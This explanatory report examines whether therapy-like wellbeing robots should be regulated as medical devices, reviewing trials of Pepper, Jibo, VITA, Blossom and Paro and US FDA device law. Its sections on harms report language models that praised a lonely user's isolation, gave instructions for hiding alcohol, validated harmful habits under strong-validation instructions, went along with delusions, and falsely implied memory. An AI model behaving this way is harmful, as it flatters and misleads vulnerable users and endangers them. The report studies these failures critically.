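# Should wellbeing robots that give therapy-like support be regulated as medical devices?

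## What is a wellbeing robot, and what does medical device regulation do?

A wellbeing robot is a physical machine that supports a person's mental state through conversation, guided exercises or companionship. Some of this support resembles psychotherapy, but makers and researchers usually present the robots as coaches or companions. The law could instead treat a wellbeing robot as a medical device, which is a product that its maker intends to diagnose, treat, prevent or relieve a disease or condition. The maker would then have to show that the robot is safe and works as claimed, and monitor harms after it is sold.

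In one example of a wellbeing robot session, at the University of Cambridge, a student sits facing Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Pepper introduces itself and asks a few yes/no questions to check that the student is willing to continue. It then asks about two recent events that mattered to the student, two things the student feels grateful for, and two accomplishments. The student answers aloud, at any length. Pepper goes through these exercises three times, for the past few weeks, the present and the weeks ahead. The exercises come from positive psychology, a branch of psychology that works on people's strengths and good experiences. Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues (2022), in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises*, ran the session with 20 people from the university, with conversations averaging about half an hour.

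Pepper's software interpreted very little of what students said. *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics* (Churamani, Axelsson and colleagues, 2022) explains that it detected variants of "yes" and "no", which moved the script along. It recorded answers to open questions, but these didn't affect what the robot said next. In some rounds, a program also estimated the student's mood from facial expression, using a camera in Pepper's forehead, and selected a stock reply based on the estimate. A student who looked pleased might hear "That sounds great, I'm happy for you." The full stock came to about 150 lines. A psychologist had reviewed the script with the team and helped them cut phrases that might sound patronising or dismissive.

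### Coaches, comfort robots and companions

Pepper was working here as a conversational coach, and Jibo, a small robot with a screen for a face, has done similar work in students' living quarters. *A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing* (Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues, 2020) describes seven sessions with Jibo, each lasting three to six minutes. Jibo asked about the student's day, led an activity, and had the student rate their mood using a set of pictures before and after. It could also suggest a session without being asked when its camera detected a face.

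Animal-like comfort robots mostly work through touch. The best known is Paro, a robotic seal that researchers have studied as a remedy for loneliness in care homes. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (Laban, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work with dog-like and cat-like robots for older people with dementia. So people with a diagnosis have often received the robots that talk least, while more talkative robots have gone mainly to students and office workers without a diagnosis.

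The commercial products in this field are home companions. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry robot that a former head of the robot vacuum company iRobot unveiled in May 2026 and that should go on sale in 2027. Its makers offer "company, comfort or even gentle coaching", which in practice means nuzzling a stressed owner and nudging one who has stared at a phone too long. In June 2026, the Chinese firm UBTech launched the U1, a line of life-sized, realistic humanoids. According to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils 'robot companion'* (2026), UBTech presents them as devices for daily companionship and emotional support, restricts them to adults, and charges 990,000 yuan (about $137,000) for the top version. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports the promise that the robot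 "will love you unconditionally".

These kinds overlap. The Familiar is shaped like an animal, is used in the home and does some coaching. Users also add roles that the designers did not plan. Laban and colleagues report that when a robot led group mindfulness in a public café, some participants saw it as a social being, others as a guiding voice or just something to focus on.

A robot's shape affects how much people expect of it. Prospective users told Cambridge researchers that a dog-like robot would be enough for reminders and sympathetic gestures, but that one offering real conversation should look more human, according to a profile of the work by Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college. People therefore expect better conversation from a humanoid robot, and scripted dialogue has had difficulty meeting that expectation.

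### Scripts and language models

In *VITA*, Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023) describe three kinds of robot coach. A pre-scripted coach speaks a fixed sequence of lines no matter what the person says. A generic coach responds to the person's words. An adaptive coach also chooses its next step to suit the person's behaviour. People who had used scripted robots complained that the robots were unresponsive and did not make them feel heard, so the researchers built an adaptive coach, also called VITA, around ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and produces open-ended replies.

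In a turn of conversation with VITA, the robot's microphone and camera pick up the person's answer. Software transcribes the speech, measures how long the person talked, and estimates from their face whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A dialogue manager uses those measurements to select the kind of response the coach should give next, and sends ChatGPT a matching prompt. ChatGPT writes the words, and the robot speaks them with lip movements and gestures.

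The change from scripts to LLMs makes a robot harder to vouch for. A psychologist can read a 150-line script in an afternoon, but nobody can read everything an LLM might say in advance, so a reviewer has to judge it from sample conversations. Users also have much more influence over where the conversation goes. Shah and Mukhanov (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, analysed 4,352 messages between 38 university students and an LLM wellbeing coach, and found that the students steered the conversation, asking for guidance and expressing emotion. If someone mentioned a panic attack, a scripted Pepper would thank them and move on to accomplishments, whereas an LLM would probably start discussing the panic attack.

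### Coaching and therapy

*Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2022), an earlier paper by the researchers behind VITA, defines coaching as a non-clinical practice that aims at wellbeing, hope and progress towards goals, and that focuses on the present and future. Therapy addresses mental health disorders and gives more attention to the past. Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes write that a robot can be appropriate for coaching but "should not be performing" therapy.

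They based this position on three small studies. They first interviewed eight prospective users and three professional coaches about a hypothetical robot, and held group discussions with the users. They then interviewed the 20 people who had just finished the Pepper session. Finally, they brought together three of those people and two coaches, who watched a demonstration and rewrote a coaching script for a robot to deliver. They sorted the transcripts from each study into themes and compared these to see where the studies agreed.

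This is a good way to learn what people want from a robot and what worries them about it. It cannot show how well a robot would work with patients, because the users were mostly Cambridge students and the Pepper volunteers had passed a screening for anxiety and depression. The rule against therapy is therefore an ethical judgement. It draws heavily on the concern of one coach in the last study, who wanted to know what Pepper would do if a user turned out to be suicidal.

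It is hard to fault as a judgement about crises, but it works less well for classifying robots, partly because the researchers hope coaching will help prevent mental health problems. Gunes told Trinity Hall that robots are no fix for depression, but could help healthy adults before their mental health deteriorates so far that they need medical help. Axelsson's doctoral thesis, *Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches* (2024), also presents the robots as a possible way to prevent mental health problems. Preventing a disease is one of the purposes that can make a product a medical device.

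The techniques do not divide neatly between coaching and therapy either. Coaches borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a standard treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. One coach in the Cambridge interviews could imagine a robot helping with behavioural activation, in which a depressed person schedules meaningful activities and tracks how they feel, though preferably with a human alongside. The accomplishments exercise that Pepper leads has also been used to ease depressive symptoms, according to Axelsson and colleagues. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) describes an LLM-powered robot that gave university students daily CBT exercises. Its builders reported less distress and short-term anxiety among the students, the kinds of outcome that a clinic would measure. The division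 by time is also loose, since Pepper's opening round is about the past.

Axelsson and colleagues say that wellbeing practices often come from thoroughly tested clinical interventions. They concluded that a robot should therefore keep to the approved wording during an exercise and vary its language only in greetings and explanations. A year later, the same three researchers used ChatGPT to generate the wording.

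Wellbeing robots also attract people who may have a mental health condition. The Cambridge team recruited students and staff to talk to a robot about gratitude. It screened them with standard questionnaires for anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-9), and excluded anyone in mental health treatment. Churamani and colleagues note that the screening ruled out several people, enough to unbalance the study's groups. They recommend that a human screen every user beforehand, but a robot delivered to someone's home comes with nobody to do the screening.

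### What device regulation does

If neither the exercise nor the user settles the matter, the answer has to depend mainly on the robot's purpose. Device law also begins with purpose, specifically the maker's. *Crafting an intended purpose*, guidance from the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and devices, defines intended purpose as the use that the maker gives for a product in its labelling, instructions or promotional material. Under this guidance, a statement of intended purpose should specify what the product does, whom it should benefit, who should use it and where. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, begins its advice on characterising medical software with the same statement, using "intended use" and "intended purpose" side by side (IMDRF, 2025).

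Suppose a company sold Pepper with its 150 lines. If it printed "reduces symptoms in adults with mild depression" on the box, the robot would have a medical purpose. The same robot probably would not have one if the company printed "leads gratitude exercises for healthy staff" instead.

Qualification is the decision about whether a product is a medical device. If it is, classification assigns it a risk class, which determines how strictly it is checked. The World Health Organization (WHO) model framework is not any country's law, but it shows the usual arrangement. It is mainly for countries without their own device rules, according to GMP Compliance's *New WHO Guideline for Medical Devices and IVDs*, and its classes run from A, for products such as tongue depressors, to D, for products such as heart valves. WHO issued a major revision in May 2023 (Sillo and Prat, 2023, *Update from the World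 Health Organization*). A talking robot doesn't fit this scale neatly, because the danger lies less in its motors than in what it might say or fail to notice.

Premarket review examines the evidence for a device before it is sold. Even the basic controls in the original framework, WHO (2017), require makers to declare that a device conforms to the rules, run a quality management system and label the product properly, and they prohibit misleading advertising. For higher classes, a regulator or an accredited body normally examines the evidence directly. This suits a product that stays the same, but VITA kept adjusting to each user over four weeks. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, reports that reviewers in the EU and elsewhere want a learning system frozen before they will assess it.

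Postmarket monitoring tracks a device's performance and harms once people are using it, largely through reports of adverse events. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, WHO advises countries to set up a reporting system early and make reporting compulsory for manufacturers as the system matures. A pinch from a robot arm is easy to recognize and report, but if a user slowly stops seeing friends after months with a companion robot, the user and others may never connect the two. Ebers finds that current requirements mainly concern physical safety, and that no established standards cover how AI devices should communicate with patients or the mental health dangers that can follow.

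### Products and professionals

The law regulates human therapy by licensing therapists. A therapist trains, qualifies, owes the patient duties such as confidentiality, and can lose the right to practise. Ebers describes European law as divided between device law, which deals with a product's physical hazards before sale, and the law on medical services, which protects the quality of care and the patient's autonomy, dignity and trust. This division works as long as a professional uses the product with the patient, as a nurse does with a blood pressure monitor, because the professional can provide the tact that the device lacks.

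When a robot guides someone through CBT exercises alone at home, no nurse is present. Ebers argues that professional law cannot make up for this, because the quality of the treatment depends on program code rather than a human operator's skill. Medical device law covers the code but has few standards for judging a conversation. Ebers concludes that robots dealing with patients will probably need ethical and legal requirements similar to those for health professionals. Because a robot has no professional licence that could be revoked, those duties would have to fall on its maker, or on the clinic or employer that provides it.

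Ebers's argument is about robots that treat patients. A robot that coaches healthy adults can fall outside both medical device law, because it has no declared medical purpose, and professional licensing, because there is no professional for a licensing board to discipline.

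## How well do wellbeing robots work, and what harm can they do?

How much this legal gap matters depends on how much the robots help or harm people. In most trials, people felt better after a few sessions. But few of those trials had a comparison group, and students and office workers can feel better or worse over a month for reasons unrelated to a robot. The best-controlled evidence comes from studies that compared the seal robot Paro with a switched-off Paro. There is less evidence on harm, and the most worrying evidence comes from chatbots.

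### Robot coaches, before and after

The most striking results are for Jibo, reported in *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students’ psychological well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2022). Thirty-five undergraduates had the robot in their dormitory rooms for its seven scripted sessions. Before the first session and after the last, they filled in Ryff's scale, a questionnaire about matters such as purpose in life and self-acceptance. Their average score rose from 21.3 to 26.0 out of 42.

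Researchers compare results across different questionnaires using an effect size called Cohen's d, which is a change divided by the spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For Jibo, d was 0.53 for mood, 0.68 for readiness to change habits, and 2.23 for wellbeing.

An effect of 2.23 is too big to accept without question. Every student had a robot, so the figure also includes the effects of anything else that changed during those weeks. More than half the students were in their first year, and the trial ran in the autumn, when many of them would have been settling in. Some may have reported improvement to please the researchers. Seven of the 42 who signed up didn't finish, and they may have been those who benefited least. Jibo could also play games, stream music and report the weather, so even if the robot did help, the exercises may not have been the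 reason.

The trial of VITA, the ChatGPT-based coach, has the same weakness and fewer participants. Spitale and colleagues gave 17 employees of a technology company one ten-minute session a week for four weeks. Scores on four of the six parts of Ryff's scale rose significantly. The median score rose from 5 to 13 for personal growth and from 8 to 17 for positive relations with others. People probably answered the questionnaire more generously the second time, since forty minutes with a robot is unlikely to have doubled the quality of anyone's relationships.

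Spitale and colleagues note that the few earlier trials of comparable length found no significant gain in wellbeing. One of them also ran for four weeks at a technology company, with scripted robots. The language model may explain the difference in results, but nobody assigned employees at random to a scripted or an adaptive coach, so the two groups could have differed from the start.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Most employees felt that the robot had listened to them, although one said "there was no real empathy". Some complained that it interrupted them or took too long to answer. VITA includes software meant to detect such awkward moments, but it detected none in the whole month. A maker who relied on the robot's logs would have missed these problems.

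People also still seem to prefer a human coach. *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (2024) describes a five-week comparison of a human coach with a robot that a human operated remotely. Participants liked both but rated the human more likeable and more intelligent.

### Loneliness

*What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* (Laban, Chiang and Gunes, 2025) analysed five sessions that 21 university students had with QTrobot, a child-sized humanoid running the language model GPT-3.5. In each session, the robot asked two questions about good experiences and one about a bad one, and encouraged the student to think about the events differently, a technique called cognitive reappraisal. Loneliness fell by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and stress by 0.06.

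These changes are modest, and there was again no comparison group. The analysis also seems to count each student's scores many times over, which would make the result look much more certain than it is. The 21 students filled in the questionnaires twice, after the first session and after the last, so they could supply at most 42 sets of scores, but the statistical model lists 753 observations.

The researchers used software to sort 560 of the students' statements into six themes. Students who talked about friendship and shared experiences tended to be lonelier and more stressed, while those who talked about academic ambitions tended to be less so. Laban, Chiang and Gunes suggest that people talk to a robot about friends because they miss having them. If that's right, a robot shouldn't be designed to treat cheerful talk about friends as a sign that someone is well. The comparisons were exploratory,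 and the researchers did not correct for making many of them, so the pattern needs testing on new people.

The same paper cites supporting evidence from an earlier trial, in which people felt less lonely after ten scripted conversations with Pepper, and from a repeat with similar results among people caring for a relative or friend. But text may be enough to reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) argues that companion chatbots also have this effect, and suggests it may be because people feel heard, which a chatbot can achieve without a body.

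### Does the body add anything?

A robot costs more than an app and is harder to maintain, so it ought to do something that an app can't. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of the two. In the study, 38 university students did CBT homework for 15 days in one of three ways. Fourteen used Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover. Twelve used a text chatbot running the same model, GPT-3.5, and twelve filled in ordinary CBT worksheets on a web page. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven.

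Students typed their answers to Blossom because the team had tried seven speech recognition packages and none handled the students' range of accents well. The robot spoke its replies aloud, tilted its head as it talked, and moved slowly up and down between turns as if breathing.

The students rated their general distress on the first and last days, using a 45-item questionnaire that therapists use to track patients' progress. Distress fell significantly with the worksheets, which were the cheapest option (d = 1.22), and with the robot, which had a smaller effect (d = 0.60). It did not fall significantly with the chatbot.

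The trial doesn't establish that the robot worked better than the chatbot. The fall in distress was statistically significant in the robot group but not in the chatbot group, a difference that can easily happen by chance when the groups are this small. The plausible range for the robot group was a fall of roughly 0 to 17 points, which overlaps heavily with the chatbot group's range of an 11-point rise to a 15-point fall. The chatbot group also began with the lowest distress, at about 54 points against 67 for the robot group, so it had less room to improve.

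The results for anxiety within a single session are just as ambiguous. Anxiety fell significantly on five of the eight compulsory days with the robot, on two with the chatbot, and on none with the worksheets. But the robot group started out much more anxious, and several students said in interviews that they had been nervous about using a robot. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have raised the anxiety that the session then relieved. When they took starting anxiety into account, students in both the robot and chatbot groups finished sessions six to seven points less anxious than the worksheet group, and the difference was slightly larger for the chatbot.

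In the optional week, students used the chatbot on 3.7 days on average, the robot on 2.1 and the worksheets on 1.1. These differences could also be due to chance. They don't support the idea that having a robot on the desk keeps people practising, although students said that seeing it reminded them to practise.

People do seem to reveal more to the robot than to the chatbot. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, analysed transcripts from 14 robot users and 12 chatbot users, apparently the same students. Trained annotators marked each reply that revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions. Between the first day and the last, the share of such replies rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. This time the researchers tested the difference between the two trends directly,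 and it was statistically significant.

More disclosure could help, since therapy depends on people saying what troubles them, but it also means the robot collects more sensitive information. The chatbot was silent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Blossom's body from that of its voice, and a speaking app might have done as well.

### Paro and the plush toy

Paro has been tested much more rigorously. In the largest randomised trial of the robot, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomised whole facilities so that residents in different groups would not share a living room. Residents got Paro, a plush toy version or their usual care. Moyle and colleagues (2018) explain in *The effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* that the toy was a Paro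 with its robotic features disabled. Residents given either seal spent 15 minutes alone with it on three afternoons a week for ten weeks.

Residents showed more pleasure with Paro than with usual care, and they were less agitated in video recordings, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. Paro's only clear advantage over the plush toy was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the emotional benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

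The plush toy had Paro's body without its behaviour, so this comparison isolates the effect of the behaviour. The Blossom trial by Kian and colleagues instead compared a robot with a machine that had no body. No trial described here has tested a talking robot against a control as strict as Paro's, such as a robot that sits on the desk while the person fills in a worksheet.

Other research on Paro is more favourable, though often less rigorous. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review of assistive devices, found seven Paro studies with significant effects on wellbeing, including mood and loneliness. That count doesn't show how large the effects were or whether a toy would produce them too. AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, a page from the Japanese institute where Paro's inventor works, cites a 60-patient randomised trial in the US and a 30% reduction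 in medication. The inventor has a stake in those results, and a trial of that size should count for less than one with 415 people.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia, reports that residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The researchers who found this recommended reserving Paro for people with low to moderate agitation. Yet Paro appeals to care homes partly as a way to calm agitated residents.

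*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) studied what happens when residents use the Paro robot without a health professional. It compared one session a week with three, over a month, among 85 people in six facilities. Caregiver burden was significantly lower with three sessions. Residents' symptoms were also milder, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper attributes this to too small a sample, which may be right, but a larger trial might also find no effect. Because every resident used Paro, the trial can only show whether more sessions work better than fewer.

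### Patients and chatbots

As in the Pepper study, screening kept the most distressed people out of these trials. Spitale and colleagues turned away eight of the 25 people they screened for having more than mild anxiety or depression. Kian and colleagues accepted students with moderate symptoms of depression but excluded those whose scores suggested more severe symptoms. Both teams had good ethical reasons, since researchers shouldn't try an untested robot on severely depressed people.

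Tests of talking robots with people who have a diagnosis can be very small. In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) tried an animal-like robot with two children, one with ADHD and one with autism, and a parent of each. The robot was meant to help each pair stay calm during a frustrating Lego game, and a researcher watching through cameras decided when it should step in. This kind of study is a sensible way to find design faults, but it can't establish a treatment effect.

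The closest trial evidence that generative AI can treat patients comes from Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group used the chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers measured both groups' symptoms again at eight weeks. The effect on depression was large, with d between about 0.85 and 0.90, and the effect on anxiety was slightly smaller. These figures compare two randomised groups, so they are much better evidence than Jibo's 2.23.

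The results still overstate the chatbot's benefit somewhat, because the trial compared it with a waiting list, and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Worksheets would have been a tougher comparison, judging by how well they did against Blossom. But the trial makes it hard to argue that a language model can't relieve the symptoms of a mental disorder.

A robot maker could not assume that this result applies to its own product. Therabot's developers had trained it on therapeutic conversations written by experts, and staff monitored what it said to participants and could intervene. Blossom ran on a general-purpose model with a two-sentence instruction that included "You are a therapist who uses cognitive restructuring". Unlike a typed chatbot, a robot that relies on speech can also mishear a depressed person and respond to something they didn't say, even if its model is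 well trained. A robot's body may change how much people trust its advice, for better or worse.

### When someone is at risk

The robot trials recorded some bad experiences. Some of Blossom's users said that dwelling on their problems had lowered their mood, or that the robot seemed to ignore what they told it. The robot also sometimes spoke as if it would remember the conversation, which misled some students because it stored nothing between sessions. Users of the chatbot had similar complaints, and one said that she would leave "feeling more upset". One robot user, however, reported fewer panic attacks. All these reports come from interviews with a few dozen people, so they can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are.

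The trials also had protections that a product might lack. Kian and colleagues screened the students and had a second copy of GPT-3.5 check every reply for problematic advice before the student saw it. The website showed a helpline number after each session. Two clinicians who read about a tenth of the transcripts found that the model kept to the spirit of the exercises, though it often departed from the worksheet to explain something or build rapport. A sample this small would probably miss a rare dangerous reply.

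To find out how models handle emergencies, researchers have tested them without users. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, sent six models messages that therapists had written to signal serious danger, including threats of suicide or violence, domestic abuse and psychosis. Clinicians then checked 180 replies for five things that a competent person would do:

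- name the danger
- show empathy
- encourage the person to seek help
- give a specific resource, such as a crisis line
- invite them to keep talking

None of the models met a satisfactory clinical standard. Claude named the danger in all of its replies, Gemini in 83%, and ChatGPT in fewer than half, although ChatGPT expressed empathy every time. When told about voices commanding awful things, ChatGPT apologised, said it could not provide the support needed, and recommended a professional. The reply was kind and the recommendation correct, but it never mentioned that someone might get hurt.

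These models date from around early 2025, and current ones may well do better. Robots may benefit less from that progress than chatbots, because a robot does not necessarily run a current model. Data protection rules prevented Li and colleagues from sending users' speech to an outside web service, so they chose a small version of Llama that could run on a local computer. It had about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading chatbots have. A maker who keeps conversations inside the house for privacy may also have to use a small model, which could be worse at noticing danger.

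Other chatbot studies have found worse failures. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) cites audits in which "chat therapists" stigmatised users, went along with delusions, and in extreme cases gave information that could help someone harm themselves. It also notes that a reply that seems harmless to a healthy person may deeply distress a vulnerable one, which is a problem for any safety case based on healthy volunteers.

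Asking people whether they like the replies won't catch these failures. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to real patients' questions without being told that some came from AI. Both groups found the AI answers clearer and more supportive than the therapists'. But the researchers had first checked every answer by hand for harmful content, so the ratings only show how people judge answers that have been screened for harm. Even then, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support.

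### Too supportive

Developers usually want a wellbeing robot to sound warm, which seems harmless up to a point. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested where that point lies. The researchers generated 80 messages in which someone describes an unhealthy habit and wants approval or help with it, covering overwork, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use. Six models answered each message once with no special instruction, once with an instruction to be supportive and friendly, and once with an instruction to "strongly validate the user's feelings" in very warm language. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the 1,440 replies from 0 (poor) to 2 (good), and the researchers checked a tenth of its scores against their own.

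| Average score from 0 to 2 | No instruction | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps boundaries | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

Ordinary supportiveness made replies somewhat more empathetic with almost no loss of safety. Strong validation added no further empathy and made everything else worse. Some replies were alarming. When a user wanted encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several models praised the isolation as strength, and one suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days. When a user asked how to hide bottles from family, several gave step-by-step instructions. Others briefly mentioned a danger and then helped anyway.

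Two of the six models, Claude and MiniMax, stayed safe under all three conditions, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The choice of model matters as much as the wording of the instruction. The test provides little evidence of how often such replies occur in ordinary use, because every message invited a bad answer and each conversation had only one turn.

Lalwani and Salam tested text, not a robot. They expect a physical body to make matters worse, since people may find an embodied adviser more credible. That prediction is plausible but unconfirmed. Makers of companion robots should be more immediately concerned that the drop in safety was especially large for loneliness, the problem many of these robots are supposed to relieve. A robot that promises unconditional love probably runs on instructions closer to the third condition than to the second.

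### Attachment and dependence

These robots work partly through attachment, so it is hard to separate dependence from success. *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* argues that coaching needs a weaker bond than companionship does, but still a fairly strong one, because changing someone's habits takes time. The students who lived with Jibo reported feeling attached to it. In rating their working relationship with the robot, they scored the emotional bond at 3.8 out of 5, higher than their agreement with it about goals or tasks. Students with a better working relationship gained more motivation to improve their wellbeing.

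None of this amounts to dependence. Someone can be fond of a robot and still see their friends, and the robot can even encourage them to. One Blossom user said the robot had told her to talk to people who cared about her, and that she then went to her best friend about problems she had been putting off. The models that praised a user's isolation would have encouraged her to withdraw instead. Whether a robot used at home for months encourages contact or isolation depends on design choices that the user never sees.

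The robot trials were too short to show whether people would see less of their friends or struggle to stop using the robot. Participants had Blossom for 15 days, VITA's users had four sessions, and students took at most 45 days to finish Jibo's seven sessions. The researchers measured mood, distress and wellbeing, but neither of these possible harms. They then took the robots back and did not report how the students felt without them a few months later.

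## When does US law treat a wellbeing robot as a medical device?

In the United States, whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, regardless of what trials show about its benefits and harms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would probably not regulate most coaching and companion robots under its current policy. Paro is different because its maker says it helps with anxiety, depression and pain. Yet Paro seems to have reached the US market without the FDA reviewing any evidence for those claims.

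### The definition of a device

Whether a wellbeing robot is a medical device depends first on section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisory committee, the Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An article also counts if its maker intends it to affect the structure or "any function of the body", provided it doesn't work mainly through chemical action, as a drug does.

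A robot is a machine, so the argument is about its purpose. The legal definition's wording about bodily functions could cover much more than the treatment of disease. A robot that slows a stressed owner's breathing affects a function of the body, but such a literal reading would also cover a rocking chair. Congress and the FDA have dealt with this mostly by making exceptions for products that promote general health.

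Intended use means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the way they sell it can all show that intent, so printing "not a medical device" on the box isn't decisive.

### Software that runs on a robot

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is a software function intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease (section 520(o)(1)(B)). The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) gives examples such as an app that plays soothing music to help with stress, or one that sends daily motivational tips to "promote a positive mental outlook". Pepper's gratitude exercises are much like those tips, and as a phone app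 they would almost certainly not be a device.

The law is less clear when a robot delivers the same exercises. In its guidance, the FDA reads the exclusion as covering "software functions, not hardware products", and says that hardware meeting the definition of a device is still a device even if it only promotes a healthy lifestyle. But the same guidance says that an excluded function stays excluded on any platform. So moving a dialogue program from a phone to a robot does not make the program a device, but the exclusion does not cover the robot's motors, sensors and fur.

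The remaining question is whether the robot's hardware has a device purpose of its own. Jibo's exercises are in its software, and its hardware mainly supplies a voice, a screen and a camera, so it would be hard to argue that its maker intends the hardware to affect anyone's bodily functions. The Familiar, by contrast, is supposed to comfort a stressed owner by nuzzling them. If its makers said that this contact lowers heart rate, it would be harder for them to argue that the hardware is not a device.

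The distinction between software and hardware may make little practical difference today. The FDA notes that much healthy-lifestyle hardware does not meet the definition of a device, and it applies its general wellness policy to hardware that does. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise distinguishes the software, which the statute excludes, from other wellness products, which depend on the FDA choosing not to enforce the rules. The distinction still matters to makers because the FDA can rewrite its own policy, but only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

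The FDA can also bring an excluded software function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and follows a set procedure. It would struggle to make that finding about companion robots from the short trials available so far. The agency must report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), it asked for public comments in July 2026 to inform its next report, on topics including overreliance and how software passes problems on to a human.

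A robot can also combine excluded functions with medical ones. If it leads gratitude exercises and treats insomnia, the insomnia treatment is still a device function. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out the agency's approach to such products. Bass, Berry & Sims warn that a product outside device law can come under it later if an update lets it analyse data, predict risk or suggest a diagnosis. A companion robot that downloads new abilities could therefore become a device after it is sold.

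### The general wellness policy

The FDA's current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on January 6, 2026. Under this policy, the FDA does not intend to examine whether a low-risk general wellness product is a device or, if it is one, whether it complies with device rules. In practice, the maker doesn't have to register with the FDA, submit the product for review, follow the device rules on labelling and manufacturing, or report adverse events. To qualify, a product must be for general wellness only and present a low risk to safety.

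The policy allows wellness claims that mention no disease and concern relaxation or stress management, sleep, mental acuity, self-esteem, weight, fitness or sexual function. A claim that a robot "helps you unwind after work" fits easily. Companionship and loneliness are not on the list, but a robot promoted only as company probably has no medical purpose, so its maker wouldn't need the policy.

A maker can also mention a chronic disease if the claim concerns healthy lifestyle choices whose link to the disease is generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional bodies. The claim must say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for software developers, treats any other phrasing as outside the policy. In one of the FDA's approved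 examples, software records when a person sleeps, works and exercises, and the maker claims that this "may help living well with anxiety" if the person's lifestyle is otherwise healthy. The policy does not allow a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder.

These phrases are so similar that some buyers will miss the difference. Someone with an anxiety disorder could reasonably read "may help living well with anxiety" and buy the robot as a treatment. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the policy does not mean anyone has shown it to be safe or effective.

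### What counts as low risk

A product fails the risk condition if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls are applied. The FDA's examples of products that fail include tanning lamps, cosmetic lasers, implants, electrical brain stimulators and a fitness test that draws blood from a vein, and the dangers the FDA describes are all physical.

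A talking robot would probably meet the condition, at least as the FDA has applied it so far. The words "intervention or technology" are broad enough to cover a language model that praises a lonely user for avoiding people, as some models did in Lalwani and Salam's tests. But the guidance gives no example of a product that is risky because of what it says to users. If the FDA considers some conversations too risky for the wellness policy, it should add such an example.

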